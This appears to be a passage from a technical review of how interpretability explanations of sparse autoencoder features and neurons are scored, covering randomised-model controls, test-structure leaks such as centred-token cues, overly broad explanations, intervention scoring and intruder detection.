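This can affect the explanation score even if Claude explains both units equally well. Suppose Claude identifies the two strongest activations among ten tokens, gives both the same value and predicts zero for the rest. If the other eight activations are zero, the Spearman correlation is 0.99. If three of those eight are instead weak activations of different sizes, it is 0.74. Claude makes the same predictions in both cases, but the unit that fires more often gets a lower score.

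This probably does not account for the whole difference. Pearson's correlation gives weak activations less influence, and Bricken and colleagues got almost identical results with it. Jermyn's ratings do not use correlations. A neuron's extra activations are also often what the test should penalise, since a neuron that responds to four unrelated things will usually fire more than a feature that responds to one.

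Sparsity might inflate units' scores, but it might also make the units easier to understand. The evidence for the second effect is mixed. Before turning to SAEs, Bricken and colleagues had trained models in which neurons typically fired one at a time, and those neurons were still polysemantic. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured how distinct a unit's activations are for different concepts, using Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. SAE features separated concepts better than the model's own neurons, but making an SAE sparser did not always improve the separation.

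*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a much larger benefit from a sparse architecture. GPT-4o-mini described 100 random neurons from a sparse model and 100 from an ordinary model of the same width. It then used each description to sort 20 new examples, half of which activated the neuron. Its accuracy was 87% for neurons in the sparse model and 67% for those in the ordinary one. Sparse neurons don't score higher just because they are inactive more often, since every neuron is tested on the same number of inactive examples. So neurons can be easier to explain than those in the Anthropic comparisons, at least when the model's design encourages them to be sparse.

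A more direct control would set each neuron's weaker activations to zero until the neuron fired as rarely as a feature, then explain and score it again. Neither Anthropic paper reports this control. It would favour neurons, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning in their strongest activations, and the threshold would remove their other meanings. If features still scored higher, sparsity could hardly explain the difference.

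### Residual-stream features and MLP neurons

Another weakness of the 2024 comparison is that Sonnet's features came from the residual stream, while its neurons came from MLP layers. In the 2023 one-layer model, the features and neurons both described the same 512 numbers. A residual-stream feature can draw on information that no single MLP layer produced, so part of the 2024 gap could come from the difference in location. An SAE trained on an MLP layer might have a smaller lead over that layer's neurons.

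The residual stream's own coordinates would have been a weak baseline, as the results of Cunningham and colleagues had suggested. MLP neurons are a stronger baseline, and a researcher without an SAE would probably study them. The comparison helps researchers choose between SAE features and MLP neurons, but it cannot isolate the effect of the SAE.

Templeton and colleagues were more concerned that the features might be copies of neurons in earlier layers. They compared the activations of a random subset of features from the smallest dictionary with those of every neuron in all preceding layers. For 82% of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, and the neurons they inspected had almost nothing in common with the corresponding features.

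*Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that 0.3 is very high for a large sample of tokens, and reports that correlations in a simulation with random activations stayed below 0.02. But random activations are a poor comparison, because features and neurons in a real model respond to the same text. A neuron that fires somewhat more on code will correlate with many features for particular kinds of code without being a copy of any of them. At a correlation of 0.3, a linear prediction from the neuron would explain only 9% of the variance in the feature's activations. The features are clearly related to earlier neurons, as they must be if the model computes them from those neurons' outputs, but most have no single neuron that could replace them.

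## Checking whether a score reflects the explanation

Features outscored neurons in both Anthropic papers, but a language model can predict activations well for reasons that have little to do with what the studied model learned, or even with the explanation. Researchers have found several ways to check for this, beginning with a control experiment in the 2023 paper.

### Features from a randomised model

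Bricken and colleagues made a control model by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer transformer, which kept the same numbers but removed the structure that training gave them. They trained an SAE on the control model's activations and ran the usual explain-and-predict test on the resulting features. The median score of these features was higher than that of the trained model's features, although it should have been low if the explanation score measured how well an SAE recovers learned concepts.

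This happens because many of the features fire on a single token, such as "span", "file" or a full stop. Shuffling the weights does not prevent this, because each token still enters the model as its own fixed list of numbers, and an SAE can pick up traces of that list in the activations. Claude can easily explain such a feature and apply the explanation almost perfectly.

The researchers therefore separated single-token features from the rest. They called a feature single-token if the same token had the largest activation in all 20 of its examples from the top activation interval. The randomised transformer had more of these features, and they tended to activate on the same token even when the activation was weak. Among the other features, the trained model's scored higher than the randomised transformer's, which scored about as well as neurons.

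This explains the result, but the definition is so loose that the feature for "the" in machine-learning text could count as single-token, even though it depends on context. In 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, used a stricter check. It placed a feature's token among 19 random tokens and measured how often the feature still fired.

Bricken and colleagues also replied more broadly that an SAE may partly be learning patterns in the text, but those patterns alone cannot explain why a feature's effects on the output make sense, because the SAE is not trained on the output weights. In the output-token test, the randomised transformer's features had a median accuracy of only 50%, well below the trained model's. Adam Jermyn's ratings also favoured the trained model, though partly because his rubric gives points for output tokens. The reply is a convincing defence of the features, but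 it relies on evidence other than the activation score.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tried the same control on larger models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of the trained models and of several randomised versions, then had Llama 3.1 70B explain 100 features from each SAE. They scored the explanations mainly by fuzzing, in which the scoring model receives passages with some tokens marked and uses the explanation to predict whether the marks are in the right places. The randomised versions scored relatively low for the smallest models, but their scores overlapped with those of the trained model for the largest.

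The researchers also ran a trained model with each token replaced by fresh random noise every time it appeared. Scores fell to about chance. High scores therefore seem to require a consistent signal from the text, which a model with random weights can still pass along.

A little algebra shows how. Suppose that **x** = D**z**, where **z** is a sparse list of the things present in the text and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

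$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z}$$

The directions have changed, but **z** is the same sparse list, and an SAE may recover it. Real networks also include non-linear steps. In toy experiments by Heap and colleagues, random networks seemed to preserve this kind of structure and perhaps strengthen it, but the researchers did not determine which effect explains their main result.

They did find a measure that separated the models. For each feature, they took the share *p*ᵥ of its total activation that fell on each token *v* in its strongest examples, and computed the entropy:

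$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of about 2.08. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features there were more abstract. In randomised models, entropy tended to be lower and did not rise in this way. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score is not enough to show that SAEs learn something from training, but they do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from it.

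They also write that Anthropic's 2023 scores distinguished well between trained and random one-layer transformers. That is true of the output-token test, but in the activation test the random model had the higher median score.

### Rules that ignore the explanation

The arrangement of a test's examples can also reveal the answers. Chen looked for this by writing explanation-free rules, which pick answers using the position, order or marking of the test items instead of the explanation.

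For OpenAI's neuron data, the rule was to predict activity throughout the first five excerpts and none in the rest. Across 400 neurons, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.227 with the true activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's. The rule works because the files list the strongest excerpts first. Chen chose it after seeing the data, and GPT-4 didn't have access to the order, so the result is not evidence that GPT-4 exploited the order. But it does mean that a predictor can get a fairly good score from information about which excerpts are strong, without any information about the tokens in them.

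Chen corrects for this by subtracting each excerpt's average from both the predictions and the true activations before correlating them. GPT-4 still scored 0.143 on this measure, so it had some success at predicting which tokens within an excerpt had higher activations.

The leak was much larger on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features with their explanations and scores. Chen examined its stored fuzzing tests for 500 random features from GPT-2 small. The passages are 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of those that activate the feature, the strongest activation is on the middle token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token has a mark reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, against 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on items where the answer is yes and on items where it is no.)

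The 0.979 depends on marks that Neuronpedia had not stored. Chen rebuilt them from the website's code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. If the code had instead placed the marks in the non-activating passages at random, the rule would score 0.880 and would no longer be clearly ahead. A rule that only counts the marks avoids this uncertainty and still scored 0.969. It worked because non-activating passages had 3.6 marks on average, while activating ones had 1.9.

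Chen found no sign that the language models used the middle-token cue. They mostly answered correctly when the cue pointed to the wrong answer, though there were only 16 such items per model. It is unclear whether they used the number of marks. They did somewhat better on features where counting marks worked well, but those features may also have been easier to explain.

Chen did not examine Anthropic's tests, but they may have a similar weakness. The 2023 paper's feature displays show a sampled token with four tokens on either side, and the test examples are also nine tokens long. If the test used the same windows, the sampled token was always in the middle.

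As a hypothetical case, suppose that all 60 windows are centred in this way, and that a feature is either on or off and fires only at the centre of 30 of them. Someone who has no explanation and predicts "active" at every centre gets 30 predictions right, raises 30 false alarms and is correct about the other 480 tokens. The correlation is

$$r = \frac{\frac{30}{540} - \frac{30}{540}\cdot\frac{60}{540}}{\sqrt{\frac{30}{540}\cdot\frac{510}{540}}\;\sqrt{\frac{60}{540}\cdot\frac{480}{540}}} \approx 0.69$$

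Spearman's coefficient is the same here, because both the predictions and the activations take only two values.

It is not known whether Claude exploited anything like this, but it could have learned the pattern from the demonstrations in its prompt. The pattern would help more with features than with neurons, which often fire on the surrounding tokens as well, so it could have widened the gap between their scores.

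A simple check would be to give Claude a different feature's explanation and leave the test items unchanged. If the score stayed high, it could not have come from the explanation. Bricken and colleagues do not report this control, but Chen ran it with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among set answers. The test passages were 64-token windows of ordinary text, cut so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere in the window. Jev scored 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, and the best rule based on a single position scored 0.015.

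On Neuronpedia's centred passages, Jev had scored 0.478 for the same features. Those passages were shorter and included fewer non-activating examples, so the cue may not explain the whole difference. The two sets of scores ranked the features similarly, with a correlation of 0.73, which suggests that the cue may inflate scores more than it changes which features rank highest. For fuzzing, Chen proposes giving non-activating passages the same pattern of marks as activating ones, but has not yet built such a test.

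### Explanations that are too broad

Even when a score does depend on the explanation, a wrong explanation can score well. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that fires on "stop" at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". An explanation that gives only the word "stop" scores high, because "stop" is present whenever the feature fires and the test contains few other uses of the word. The paper describes such explanations as having good recall but poor precision. The feature itself has high specificity to the word "stop" but low sensitivity, because it fires on only some uses of the word.

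Anthropic's out-of-context examples help with this, but perhaps less than one would hope. Suppose the feature fires on one token in each of 30 windows, another 20 windows contain "stop" in other phrases, and 10 random windows do not contain it. If Claude predicts activity on every "stop", the correlation is 0.76. Without the 20 out-of-context windows, it would be 1. An explanation that is too narrow, such as "'stop' after 'don't'", would score 0.81 if it accounted for 20 of the 30 activations. Either score would look good, even though both explanations are wrong about when the feature fires.

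Testing an explanation on more text would help, but predicting an activation for every token takes a lot of compute. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) ask the scoring model for simpler answers. In detection, the model reads whole passages and says which ones activate the feature. In fuzzing, which Heap and colleagues used, it says whether marked tokens activate the feature. An explanation that names the right word but leaves out its context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so the researchers recommend using both.

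They estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each:

| Test | With Llama 3.1 70B | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Activation prediction, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Activation prediction, token by token | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The all-at-once method again requires the model's token probabilities. The table does not include Anthropic's shortcut of having Claude write all 540 predictions in one reply.

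Tests that use less compute do not solve the "stop" problem if the non-activating passages are random. If one random passage in 500 contains "stop" in another phrase, a test with 100 non-activating passages has only an 18% chance of including one. EleutherAI acknowledged that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision. It suggested taking them from similar features, or having a model write passages that fit the explanation and checking whether the feature fires on them. The second method would show that the "stop" explanation is too broad if the model wrote "the bus stop", but not if it wrote only "don't stop".

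Paulo and colleagues also compared the tests with human ratings of 81 explanations. Fuzzing had the highest correlation with the ratings, at 0.69, followed by activation prediction at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. But *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* reports that fuzzing is unreliable when explanations are reworded. Differences between features then accounted for only about a quarter of the variance in fuzzing scores, compared with more than 80% for detection and activation prediction. With newly drawn example passages, the share for activation prediction fell to about zero. Average scores were much more stable, so these tests may be good enough to compare large groups of features even if they cannot reliably rank individual ones.

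Careful explanations can also score poorly. In a project from late 2025, Parkhamchuk and Payne had interpretability researchers write explanations for 27 features of Gemma-2-2B after testing prompts and changing the features' activations. These explanations averaged 58% on detection, compared with 85% for those from EleutherAI's automated pipeline. In one case, the human explanation covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date" and scored 59%, while the automated one, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the qualifications led the scoring model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to make mistakes. Yet when they checked 50 of the pipeline's explanations by hand, they judged 19 inadequate.

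### Whether the explanation describes a cause

An explanation may predict when a unit fires but be wrong about what the unit does for the model. Huang and colleagues tested this in 2023 on 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's work. They first checked the explanations against new sentences, many of them designed to include the described concept. The neurons fired on 64% of the text that matched their explanations, and 50% of the text on which the neurons fired matched the explanations.

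They then replaced neurons' activations while the model was running. For example, they gave GPT-2 XL the prompt "The year after 2023 is" but set some neurons to their values for the year 2000. If those neurons encoded the year, the model should output 2001. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their explanations worked about as well as choosing them at random. Choosing neurons whose activations closely tracked the concept worked much better, so the layers contained neurons that affected the output, but the explanations were a poor guide to finding them.

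This result may not carry over to SAE features. Huang and colleagues found no task where changing a single neuron changed the model's answer in the expected way, which suggests the concepts were spread over many neurons. SAEs are meant to represent each such combination of neurons as a single feature.

Paulo and colleagues developed intervention scoring to test causal explanations of features directly. They change a feature's activation while the model writes, then measure how much more probable a scoring model finds the explanation after reading the altered text than after reading normal text:

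$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(\text{explanation} \mid \text{altered text})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(\text{explanation} \mid \text{normal text})\right]$$

A strong enough change can force the model to produce the same few words whatever the prompt, which would be easy to explain but not very informative. The researchers therefore compare features only when the changes shift the model's output probabilities by the same amount.

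In Gemma 2 9B, features from a trained SAE scored higher than those from an untrained one, and real explanations scored higher than random ones. Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. One feature, for instance, makes the model write words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple pattern. The researchers wrote separate explanations for the two tests, so the negative correlation does not mean that explanations that predict activations well are wrong about causes. Some features may just be easier to describe by their effects.

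Parkhamchuk and Payne found a feature for which the explanation they considered correct had the lower detection score. A researcher's causal explanation, that the feature anticipates a next token related to applications, scored 55%. The automated explanation, which described the input text, scored 85.5%. Choosing the explanation with the higher score would have meant discarding the causal one.

### Tests without a written explanation

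A low score may also come from a bad explanation of a feature that is easy to understand. One way to tell a bad explanation from a feature that is hard to understand is to give the evaluator examples of text that activates the feature instead of the explanation.

Anthropic tried this in August 2024 with two tests, which Lindsey, Cunningham and Conerly (2024) describe in *Circuits Updates*. In the contrastive test, a model writes two sentences that are as similar as possible, except that only one involves a given concept, such as photosynthesis or sarcasm. Claude then sees examples for a feature that fired on only one of the sentences and has to say which sentence it was. The researchers wanted to catch features that seem to represent a concept but respond to it inconsistently, such as a "flower" feature that fires on one description of a flower but not another. In the sort test, Claude sees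 examples for two features and decides which one another passage is more likely to activate.

The team used these tests, with Claude 3 Haiku as the evaluator, to compare different kinds of SAE. They had selected the measures that improved as the SAEs' training loss fell, because they had concluded from earlier experiments that lower loss meant better features, so those measures are not independent evidence for that belief. Lindsey and colleagues presented the work as preliminary and said that the tests covered only one notion of interpretability.

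Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, used a test called intruder detection. The evaluator sees five passages, four of which activate the feature, and must find the one that doesn't. Guessing would give 20% accuracy. People averaged 65% on 56 features from a small language model, and their scores for individual features correlated at 0.85 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Claude tended to do worse than the people, so it was probably not relying on patterns too obscure for them to see.

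The researchers also tried a version that needs less compute, replacing the evaluator with a small model that measures how similar passages are. Its results matched human judgments less closely, probably because it gave too little weight to the highlighted tokens.

Intruder detection removes the effect of a badly written explanation, but it would probably not distinguish a trained model from a randomised one. If a feature fires only on "span", four passages will have "span" highlighted and the intruder will be obvious, whether or not the model has learned anything.
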